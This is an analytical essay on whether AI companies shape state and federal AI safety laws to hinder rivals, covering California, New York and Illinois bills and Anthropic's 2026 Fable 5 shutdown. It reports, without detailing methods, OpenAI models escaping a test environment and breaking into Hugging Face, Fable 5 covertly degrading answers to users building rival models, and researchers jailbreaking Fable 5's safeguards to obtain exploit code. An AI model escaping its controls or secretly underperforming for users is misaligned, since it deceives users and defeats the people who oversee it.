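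Anthropic took a position in between, offering in July 2024 to support the bill if Wiener amended it. It asked him to remove a planned Frontier Model Division, the rules for cloud companies and the criminal penalties, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*. It also wanted the state to penalize a violation only if it caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety. Wiener accepted many of these requests and rejected many others. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic was "not certain of this" and still disliked parts of the text, including the audit rules and what it considered overly broad whistleblower protections (Anthropic, 2024).

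Most of these amendments made the bill lighter for everyone it covered, so a company that wanted to burden its rivals would have had little reason to ask for them. Some also benefited Amazon and Google, which had invested in Anthropic and would have been subject to the bill's cloud rules. Critics can point to one sentence in Amodei's letter, where he called the compliance burden feasible "for companies like ours". He went on to say that the bill would affect Anthropic and other large labs while largely exempting smaller companies, which was correct under the thresholds as written.

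Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to a large system's most basic functions wherever people used it. His first objection is awkward for anyone who opposed the bill on behalf of start-ups, because if small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the obvious remedy is to regulate the companies that make them.

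### How SB 53 shrank

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a different approach, and Wiener based SB 53 on their June 2025 report. The bill relies mainly on public disclosure. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties apply only to those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

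Such a company must publish a framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risks, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it manages the models it uses internally. It must follow the framework, review it every year and publicly explain any material change within 30 days. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played in them. It must also send the state's emergency office a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

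The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic later reused this definition in its draft federal bill. The definition applies only if the model does one of the following:

- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
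- It carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or acts without such oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Harm does not count if it comes from information that people could easily find elsewhere or from lawful activity of the federal government. A fall in a company's share value does not count either.

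Wiener narrowed the bill considerably over the summer. In September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the changes and said they were made "to address opposition concerns".

| Provision | Summer 2025 | Final text, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue line for the main duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
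| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Casualties in the risk definition | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Cyberattacks in the risk definition | Model conducts or assists one | Model acts without meaningful human oversight |
| Theft of a model's parameters | Developer must always report it | Developer must report it if someone dies or is injured |
| Who can change the thresholds | Attorney General | Legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |

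The lower casualty figure widened the definition, but almost every other change weakened the law. Under the final wording, a model that helped a human hacker shut down a hospital network would probably fall outside the definition, no matter how many people died.

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright. TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, opposed it unless Wiener amended it. None of this proves who wrote which change. The San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener for his correspondence with the industry but received no reply, and legislative officials declined to release it. The Public Press also found that Anthropic had spent $200,000 on lobbying over the bill, so it may have asked for some of the cuts itself.

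OpenAI did not endorse SB 53, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in Fortune that it lobbied against the bill. On 11 August 2025 its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Lehane (2025) pointed out in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* that OpenAI had just said it would sign the European code and had already committed to federal testing. Under his proposal, California's law would therefore have required nothing more of OpenAI. Meta had refused to sign the code, so it would have had to sign a federal agreement or comply with the state law in full. Lehane also asked for an exemption for smaller developers, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that OpenAI wanted to use regulation against them.

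### What the law added for Anthropic

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after Wiener's final amendments. It was the only major AI company to publicly support the bill, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025). The version it endorsed did not require audits. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that the bill also does not make developers liable for harm that others do with their models.

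A year earlier, in his letter to Newsom on SB 1047, Amodei had warned that if the state only required transparency, companies could publish very weak safety plans and face nothing worse than public disapproval. SB 53 improves on that a little, because the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework or lying about it, but the developer still writes the framework. A $1 million fine is about 0.014 per cent of Anthropic's annualized revenue, which Amodei put at $7 billion that October.

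Anthropic acknowledged that SB 53 changed little. It had published its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023 and already released a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety tests, with each new model. In a post before the law took effect in January 2026, Anthropic described it as "formalizing achievable transparency practices that responsible labs already voluntarily follow", and said it would stop developers from quietly dropping those practices as competition grew. Wiener's office noted in a California State Senate press release that Meta, Google and OpenAI had also made voluntary safety commitments. For these companies, the extra work was therefore mostly reporting to the state and protecting whistleblowers.

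Anthropic also limited what it was legally bound to do. It wrote a new Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document that may go further than the law. California can fine Anthropic for breaking the framework but, under this arrangement, not for abandoning a promise that appears only in the policy.

Anthropic's proposal, published on 7 July 2025, had fewer duties than SB 53 but could have reached more companies. It would have covered frontier developers with about $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion in annual research or capital spending, according to PPC Land. These developers would have had to publish a safety framework and system cards, be truthful about them, and protect whistleblowers. They would have had 30 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. The proposal addressed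 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, as well as models that act against their developers' intentions. It did not include California's requirements to report on incidents and internal use.

Nine days later the Assembly committee proposed the same $100 million revenue threshold, saying it wanted to avoid overburdening start-ups. If Anthropic influenced that amendment, it helped add an exemption to a bill that had used only a compute threshold. Critics can fairly object that Anthropic chose a figure low enough to cover challengers with a fiftieth of its present revenue or less. That objection applies less to the law, because the legislature raised the threshold to $500 million and Anthropic still endorsed the bill.

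### New York rewrites its bill

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores wrote and sponsored the bill, which was stricter than SB 53. It covered developers based on training cost instead of revenue, banned the release of unsafe models, and allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also required developers to report the theft of a model within 72 hours, even if no one had yet been harmed.

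Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that month that the company had taken no official position on the bill, but that he thought it was too broad and might endanger smaller companies. Gounardes replied that he had designed it not to apply to small companies. Anthropic has been accused of harming start-ups, but here Clark was defending them against a bill that would also have bound Anthropic.

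Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to sign. In December she proposed replacing the entire bill with text taken almost word for word from SB 53 (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, 2025). Legislators won back only a handful of stronger provisions, according to City & State New York (2025). Hochul signed the bill on 19 December on condition that they amend the law early in 2026. Her approval message argued that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*, 2025).

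The amendment covers only developers with more than $500 million in revenue, cuts the fines to $1 million and $3 million, and drops the ban on releasing unsafe models. It keeps the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California. But the San Francisco Public Press points out that for most incidents the 72 hours now begin only after someone has suffered harm.

Gounardes told the paper that Hochul's office insisted on the California approach, and that he "felt a lot of pressure from the VC community", naming Andreessen Horowitz. The paper's own account is harsher, calling the result a law that industry preferred, although 73 of the 79 letters that legislators received about the original bill had supported it. The evidence for industry influence is good, since a sponsor has described the pressure and the text changed in the way lobbyists wanted. There was also a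 respectable reason for the change, because without it national developers would have had to follow two different sets of rules. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* mentions this concern.

If companies captured the RAISE Act, they did so by weakening it, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. Sacks had made a different charge against Anthropic two months before. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the version that Hochul signed.

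### Audits in Illinois

Illinois became the first of the three states to require yearly outside audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law closely follows those of California and New York, with the same $500 million threshold and penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes detailed rules on the auditor's competence, conflicts of interest and publishing the report.

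Sources disagree about whether New York's law requires audits. WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) says the state requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify, whereas Davis Wright Tremaine finds no audit requirement in either New York or California. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says New York passed an audit requirement but dropped it during negotiations with industry, which suggests that Davis Wright Tremaine is right about the final text.

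OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315. TechNet objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without any national standards. The objection is fair, but the problem is smaller than it sounds because the auditors check each company against the safety commitments it wrote. A developer with a vague framework may find the audit easy to pass.

Anthropic's support for SB 315 was a limited concession, because its March 2025 policy already provided for an outside review of its procedures about once a year. Anthropic could set the scope of that review itself. Under SB 315, the state sets the rules and the company can no longer cancel the review. Anthropic's position is also firmer than the one it took on SB 1047, when mandatory audits were among its remaining concerns.

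### OpenAI changes sides

In July 2026 OpenAI learned that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. A month later it asked California to make SB 53 stricter by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into another organization's computers, and to strengthen their cybersecurity throughout development. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI had just made such improvements itself, and that they took "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

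This episode fits the accusation better than any other in the states. OpenAI, a leading developer, paid for an expensive safeguard and then asked for the law to require it of others. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the expense could protect OpenAI from competitors if the requirements eventually reached smaller companies. He also thought the protections might be necessary. The break-in by OpenAI's own models was a good reason to want them, though an embarrassing one, and it makes the company's request look less like an attempt to hold back rivals.

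On 9 September OpenAI endorsed four more California bills and called for national rules. Two of the bills concern auditors. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law to register with the state by 2029, and forbids auditors from checking their own earlier work. SB 813 lets the state designate qualified organizations to assess AI risks. Newsom signed both the same day. The Business Software Alliance had opposed them because it feared California would create a separate system while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

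These endorsements are weak evidence of anything, because the legislature had already passed the bills and neither auditing law requires a developer to have an audit, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. One of the two laws could still help large companies, because under it an audit can reduce a company's liability if its system harms someone. A rich developer can buy that protection every year, but a start-up may not be able to afford it. A revenue exemption would not solve this, because it only removes a requirement, and the start-up's problem is missing out on a benefit. Nine days later Newsom ordered officials to speed up both laws and to consider placing approved assessors inside frontier companies, so audits may not stay voluntary.

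Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, admits that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of these bills and attributes its change of position to the recent jump in capabilities. He also writes that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but this is true only of the finished laws. The company had lobbied against SB 53 when it was a bill.

### The money

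Campaign spending is further evidence, besides their letters to governors, of what the people behind these companies wanted. The largest fund is Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it stays formally independent of candidates. It had more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others, and it campaigned for three months against the stricter version of the RAISE Act. Its main target was Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. A related group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, the American Innovators Network, spent over $100,000 on digital advertisements and sent New Yorkers text messages warning that the act would destroy jobs. Meta put $65 million into two super PACs of its own, mostly to help California candidates friendly to the technology industry.

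On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. That month a committee linked to the group spent $450,000 to help Bores. Leading the Future had by then spent about $1.1 million against him. Hochul received money from both camps. Bores co-hosted a fundraiser with AI experts and engineers that brought in nearly $250,000 for her re-election, and she raised more in San Francisco with the help of Ron Conway, an investor who backs Leading the Future.

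Anthropic's opponents therefore had several times as much to spend, and they used it to push for weaker state laws. Brockman's donations are personal, but they seem inconsistent with OpenAI's claim that it supported the RAISE Act, because they helped pay for a campaign against one of the act's sponsors.

### Start-ups and existing practice

The table sets out the public positions. A dash marks a company with no documented position of its own.

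| Bill | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google and Meta | Investors and trade groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Opposed; wanted federal rules | Asked for amendments, then gave qualified support | Both raised concerns | Andreessen Horowitz and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Wanted the EU code or a federal agreement to count as compliance; supported the law later | Endorsed the narrowed bill | Neither supported it publicly | Chamber of Progress opposed; TechNet opposed unless amended |
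| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Supported the signed version | No official position on the first version, though Clark criticized it; welcomed the signed one | — | Leading the Future and American Innovators Network campaigned against |
| SB 315, Illinois, 2026 | Supported | Supported | — | TechNet objected to the audits |
| SB 813 and AB 1405, California, 2026 | Endorsed after passage | — | — | Business Software Alliance opposed |

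Sacks's complaint that state rules damage start-ups is mostly wrong about these laws. Under SB 53, a company that has never trained a model above 10^26 FLOP has no duties, whatever its revenue, so nearly every start-up that builds products on someone else's model is exempt. A start-up that trains a model above that threshold has some duties even if it has no revenue, but if it can pay for the training run, which takes roughly $70 million in computing, it can pay to comply. It must publish a short report with each model, including the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must also report serious incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and follow the whistleblower rules.

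The revenue threshold exempts some well-funded laboratories from the main duties. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, raised billions of dollars before it had a product to sell. New York's original threshold, based on training cost, could have covered such a company.

Start-ups had a better argument against SB 1047, which was that it could hurt even companies it did not cover. Many start-ups build on open-weight models such as Meta's Llama. If Meta had faced liability for what strangers did with a modified copy, it might have stopped releasing the largest versions, and the start-ups would have lost a cheap alternative to buying access from OpenAI or Anthropic. An exemption for small companies does not prevent that. SB 53 largely avoids the problem because a developer can still publish a model's parameters as long as it explains how it manages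 the risks.

The cynical reply that developers endorse only what they already do is much better supported. It describes SB 53 almost exactly, by Anthropic's own account, and it describes OpenAI's request of August 2026. It applies less well to the Illinois audits and least well to SB 1047, since Anthropic gave qualified support to that bill even though it would have let the state sue the company over inadequate safeguards.

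### The four questions

Anthropic accepted SB 1047 in 2024, before any developer's model had reached 10^26 FLOP, which counts in its favour. Claude Opus 4 had probably passed that threshold by the time Anthropic endorsed SB 53. OpenAI's record is worse. It opposed one Californian bill, lobbied against the next, and asked the state for stricter rules only after building the safeguards it wanted those rules to require. The accusation would explain that sequence, but the attack on Hugging Face explains it at least as well.

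Epoch AI's estimates suggest that the compute threshold Anthropic endorsed covered few companies other than Anthropic and xAI at the time. More companies will cross it as training runs grow, and the $500 million revenue threshold does not rise with the industry's revenue. When Newsom signed the law, the California Governor's Office (2025) noted that a state department can recommend a new definition each year. Only the legislature can adopt it.

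The laws added little to any frontier developer's costs, and nothing to those of most companies that backed them. Rules that cost so little to follow do little to hinder rivals. They may also do little to protect the public, which is the more serious criticism of SB 53.

Anthropic kept supporting state regulation when the White House attacked it and its competitors' backers outspent it, but it compromised on what the laws should require. In 2024 it told Newsom that transparency without stronger incentives was not enough. It later accepted a law built mainly on transparency, and then backed compulsory audits in Illinois. OpenAI changed its positions more often. It backed compulsory audits while the Illinois bill was still before the legislature, and in August 2026 it also asked California for stricter rules. The Illinois audits do not begin until 2028, so it is too early to know whether OpenAI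 would still support such rules if they delayed one of its own releases.

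## Anthropic's Mythos-class models, its June 2026 proposal and the federal order that took them offline

The state laws require developers to publish documents and report incidents, but they don't let officials stop a release. On 10 June 2026, Anthropic proposed giving governments that power. The day before, it had started selling Claude Fable 5, by most accounts the most capable model then available to the public. This timing fits the charge that leading developers use regulation against rivals more closely than in any other case.

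| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic drops its commitment to pause if its safeguards fall behind |
| April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and gives it only to selected organisations |
| 2 June | President Trump signs an order for voluntary government review of frontier models before release |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected organisations |
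| 10 June | Anthropic publishes its Advanced AI Framework and apologises for a hidden restriction in Fable 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
| 26 June | The department lets some American organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to customers the government has approved |
| 30 June | The department lifts its controls, and Fable 5 returns the next day |

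### The end of the pause commitment

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, set safeguards for each level of capability. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put them in place before its models reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The promise expressly covered the training of more powerful models, according to the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

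In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a member of the company pointed out that the policy had always let Anthropic revise its main commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. This fairly answers the charge that Anthropic broke a promise, but it also means the pause was never as firm as many readers had assumed.

A sincere company might well have dropped the promise and asked for a law that bound everyone, because a pause by one company does little good if its rivals carry on. A self-interested company might have done the same. Anthropic asked for a law less than four months after dropping the promise, and the content of its proposal is better evidence of its motives than the timing.

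The new policy also required Anthropic to publish regular risk reports on its models and have outsiders review them. Both ideas reappeared in the June proposal.

### Project Glasswing

Mythos Preview belonged to a new capability tier above Opus, until then Anthropic's most capable line. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that the company kept the model from the public partly because it was so good at getting past cybersecurity defences. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The software's owners needed time to repair these flaws before attackers could exploit them.

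Anthropic therefore gave the model to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, that look after important software.

AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* describes an April analysis in ProMarket that argued Glasswing could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American law against agreements that restrain trade. The members shared technical information and had exclusive use of a model that Anthropic described as far ahead of any model on sale to the public. American courts would ask whether the cooperation stayed close to its stated purpose and whether the members had arranged it to serve their competitive interests. A court could answer both questions without deciding whether the safety reason was sincere.

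Google's membership weakens the complaint as it applies to frontier rivals, since Anthropic was sharing its best model with one of its most direct competitors. The complaint is stronger for a small security company outside the group, which could not buy the same tool. Anthropic's caution also meant giving up about two months of general sales from its new tier.

### A voluntary review with a classified threshold

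Meanwhile, the White House was working on its own way to get early access to such models. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, who had already left his White House post, raised concerns. He signed a reduced version on 2 June, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up classified tests of cyber ability and a voluntary arrangement for early government access to models. The director of the National Security Agency would use the tests to decide when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Under the arrangement, a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it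 to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government could choose together. Under a separate clause, none of this authorized compulsory licensing or approval.

The order leaves the definition of the threshold to an intelligence agency, which avoids the difficulty of writing a threshold on tested ability into law. But a company approaching the threshold can't look it up and has to ask where it is. A developer whose staff already work with the agencies will find that easier than a newcomer, and Anthropic later said that it had worked closely with officials since April as they developed the approach.

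The order still imposed no requirements on companies that chose not to take part. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called it voluntary in form but noted that it was the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release.

### Fable 5 and the hidden restriction

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5, the less restricted version, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen for dangerous requests. If a request concerned cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user received a notice.

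A paragraph on page 13 of the 319-page system card disclosed that Fable 5 would give weaker answers to users who asked about building frontier language models, without telling them, according to AI Central's *Grounded*. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reprints the original text. The methods included changing the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal workings. The restriction applied to work such as preparing the main training run, spreading training across many chips, and designing the chips. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations, according to the passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

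In the system card, Anthropic (2026) said it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and the restriction would enforce that rule against the companies most willing to break it.

The protest began within hours. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and writes Interconnects, asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier here as it had for biology. He thought the company had mixed reasonable safety measures with "quietly rolled-out market entrenchment tactics". Dean Ball, co-author of the proposal to regulate companies instead of models, called the policy "secret sabotage" and wrote that it greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety hype to justify monopoly (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability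 limits on Claude Fable 5*).

Jeremy Howard, who had opposed licensing in 2023, objected that Anthropic was exempt. It could still use its best model for frontier research, so he expected the frontier to keep advancing while the gap between Anthropic and everyone else grew. He suggested instead that the company with the top model agree not to use it for frontier development, and that everybody else have access. A company worried only about the pace of AI might have offered such a rule, since it would have slowed the leader and helped the followers.

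On 10 June Anthropic said it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, and developers who reached the model through their own software would be told why a request was refused. Anthropic revised the system card the next day but kept the restriction. It told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a ban on building competing systems was standard across the industry, and also cited national security, saying it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips.

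In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the new notices but would have preferred Anthropic to drop these refusals entirely. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* argues that the restriction was legitimate even if the motive was partly commercial, and that the serious mistake was keeping it secret.

The defence makes business sense, since few companies help competitors copy their products, but the safety argument is weaker. In the same system card, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was well below its own engineers at AI research and that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress. A model can still give a rival useful help without reaching that level, and Anthropic admitted it was unsure how severe the risk was. But its worry was about developers with poor safeguards, and the classifier responded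 to the subject of a request regardless of who sent it. For biology, Anthropic was setting up a programme to let vetted users past the block. A similar programme for careful AI developers would have matched its stated reason better.

The restriction also affected competitors unevenly. OpenAI and Google could use their own models to help write training code, whereas a small laboratory or an academic group building open models had to rent access to someone else's. Anthropic gave up only a tiny share of its traffic. This is close to what Salop and Scheffman meant by raising rivals' costs, and no law was required. The effect was probably modest, because rivals could still use Opus 4.8 or another company's model, though Anthropic's head of product management, Dianne Na Penn, told Goldman that Fable 5 scored 10 to 20 points higher than those.

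### What the Advanced AI Framework asked for

Anthropic published its proposal for a law the same day it apologised. The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either have more than $500 million a year in AI revenue, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The compute threshold is a tenth of California's, and many companies can afford to cross it, so the company-size threshold mainly determines which companies are covered. Unlike California's, it counts only AI revenue, so a business software company with $2 billion in sales but little income from AI could escape. It would also cover a laboratory that spends billions before it sells anything, which SB 53 does not. An agency would review the criteria at least once a year, and Anthropic suggested that a threshold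 based on capabilities might later replace the compute threshold.

The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* says Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI met the test in June 2026, with Meta as a possible fifth. The list is probably too short, because Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia also develop AI models and have research budgets that could easily exceed $1 billion. Any of them would qualify once it trained a model above the compute threshold. All of these companies are either frontier developers or among the richest technology companies in the world.

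The companies just outside the proposal's scope are harder to identify, because few publish their AI spending. Mistral is a likely candidate, since it had already passed the compute threshold but may not have been large enough to be covered. DeepSeek-V3 fell below the compute threshold, but a later DeepSeek model might pass it, and coverage would then depend on the company's size. Saudi Aramco had trained a model above the compute threshold by 2025, but its oil revenue would not count toward the size threshold.

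A covered developer would have to test its models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The table compares the main duties with what Anthropic was already doing.

| Duty in the framework | Anthropic's position in June 2026 | What the law would add |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework, and a system card for each major advance | Already did both | Yearly certification to the agency, with penalties for serious misstatements |
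| Publish a risk report at least every six months | Already published risk reports | A legal deadline |
| Engage an independent evaluator, who publishes a review | Had a policy of outside review and used outside testers | Legal rules on the evaluator's access and independence |
| Report critical incidents within 15 days | Already had a similar duty in California | A national agency to report to |
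| Protect models from theft and test the protections | Already had a security programme | Reports to the agency on the kinds of weakness found |
| Face fines linked to worldwide revenue, and a possible block on deployment | Faced similar powers in the EU from August 2026 | The same exposure in its home market |

In its own summary, Anthropic identifies regular risk reports and independent evaluators as the disclosure duties that go beyond the laws of California and New York. Its February policy already included both, so the claim that Anthropic asks for what it already does is well founded on disclosure. The framework's enforcement provisions, however, would place a burden on the company.

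Anthropic also wanted channels for developers to report distillation attacks to the agency and to one another. These channels would help the leading developers, whose models are most worth copying, but would not prevent a smaller company from training a model in other ways.

### Blocking a model, and limits on the agency

Anthropic offered a range of options for the blocking power. Under the main one, the agency could act when a developer had not completed the required reports, or when the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. It could also act if the developer's assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with the safeguards working. The agency could then seek fines, stop the developer from deploying further covered models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already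 in use.

The framework also sets out possible limits on the agency's power. Legislators could require it to go to court for any remedy, with temporary orders for imminent catastrophes. They could forbid it to act on its own estimate of the risk. It would have to treat equally capable models equally, and a developer could ask a court for a fast review.

Anthropic had a particular reason to want equal treatment. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department had labelled it a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. A company in that position would expect officials to use a vague blocking power against it first.

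If legislators adopted all the limits, an agency that thought a model was dangerous could do nothing about it as long as the paperwork was complete and the evaluator disagreed. Much would then depend on who chose the evaluator. Anthropic acknowledged that companies might shop for a lenient one, and suggested that the agency rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in high-stakes cases.

None of the listed remedies stops a developer from training a more capable model, so the proposal would not restore the pause that Anthropic gave up in February. A critic can reasonably ask why Anthropic did not propose a pause for all developers if competition was the only obstacle to one.

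The framework is less convenient for the industry on state laws. Anthropic opposed federal preemption unless Congress passed a law at least as strong as the framework, and even then wanted the preemption to be narrow. Complying with the federal law would not protect a company from lawsuits under state law. These terms are hard to reconcile with corrosive capture.

### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic received an export-control directive from the Commerce Department at 5:21 on the Friday afternoon, two days after publishing the framework. It barred the company from giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality,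 so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. Its other models stayed available.

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later traced the concern to a report from researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor and Glasswing member. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anonymous sources also suggested that the government feared a China-linked group might gain access to Mythos in the same way, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* treats this as unconfirmed.

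Anthropic objected that the flaws were minor and that models already on the market could find them without any trick. It said nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. It argued that narrow jailbreaks exist for every model, so applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company repeated that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

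According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every model the company tested later could reproduce the exploit in the Amazon report, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its own small models, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. If the tests were accurate, the directive did little to reduce danger. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and most of what outsiders know about the directive comes from the company, so officials may have had reasons they did not disclose.

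Their alarm was also easy to understand, and Anthropic had little reason to be surprised that the government acted. It had spent two months describing models of this class as too dangerous for general release. Only the safeguards separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5, and a respected partner had now reported that somebody could get round them. According to Politico's reporting, cited in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), Amodei had also resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

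### The price of getting back online

Access returned in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic, by letter, to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (quoted in Fortune, 2026), a group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 remained off until the department lifted all the controls on 30 June, about 18 days after the directive, and customers could use it again on 1 July.

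Before then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also refused more of paying customers' harmless requests, especially in ordinary programming. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, report malicious activity and help develop standards for future models. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to work alongside the government's testers, and significant computing power.

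Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners began drafting a common way to score jailbreaks. A jailbreak would score higher if it gave users abilities they could not get from existing tools, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to turn into a real attack, and was easy to find. These criteria are sensible, but they deserve some suspicion because Anthropic was helping to write a standard that officials might later use to judge it. By Anthropic's account, the technique in the Amazon report would have scored low on the first criterion, so a government using this system would have had less reason to act in June.

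A shared standard could also burden small developers more than leading ones. Anthropic planned to monitor the main channels around the clock for reports of jailbreaks and to start work on a fix as soon as it confirmed a severe one. A small developer would struggle to staff that work. In June, though, the standard was a voluntary draft that other companies could join, and Anthropic had not asked Congress to make it law.

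### GPT-5.6 and the government's customer list

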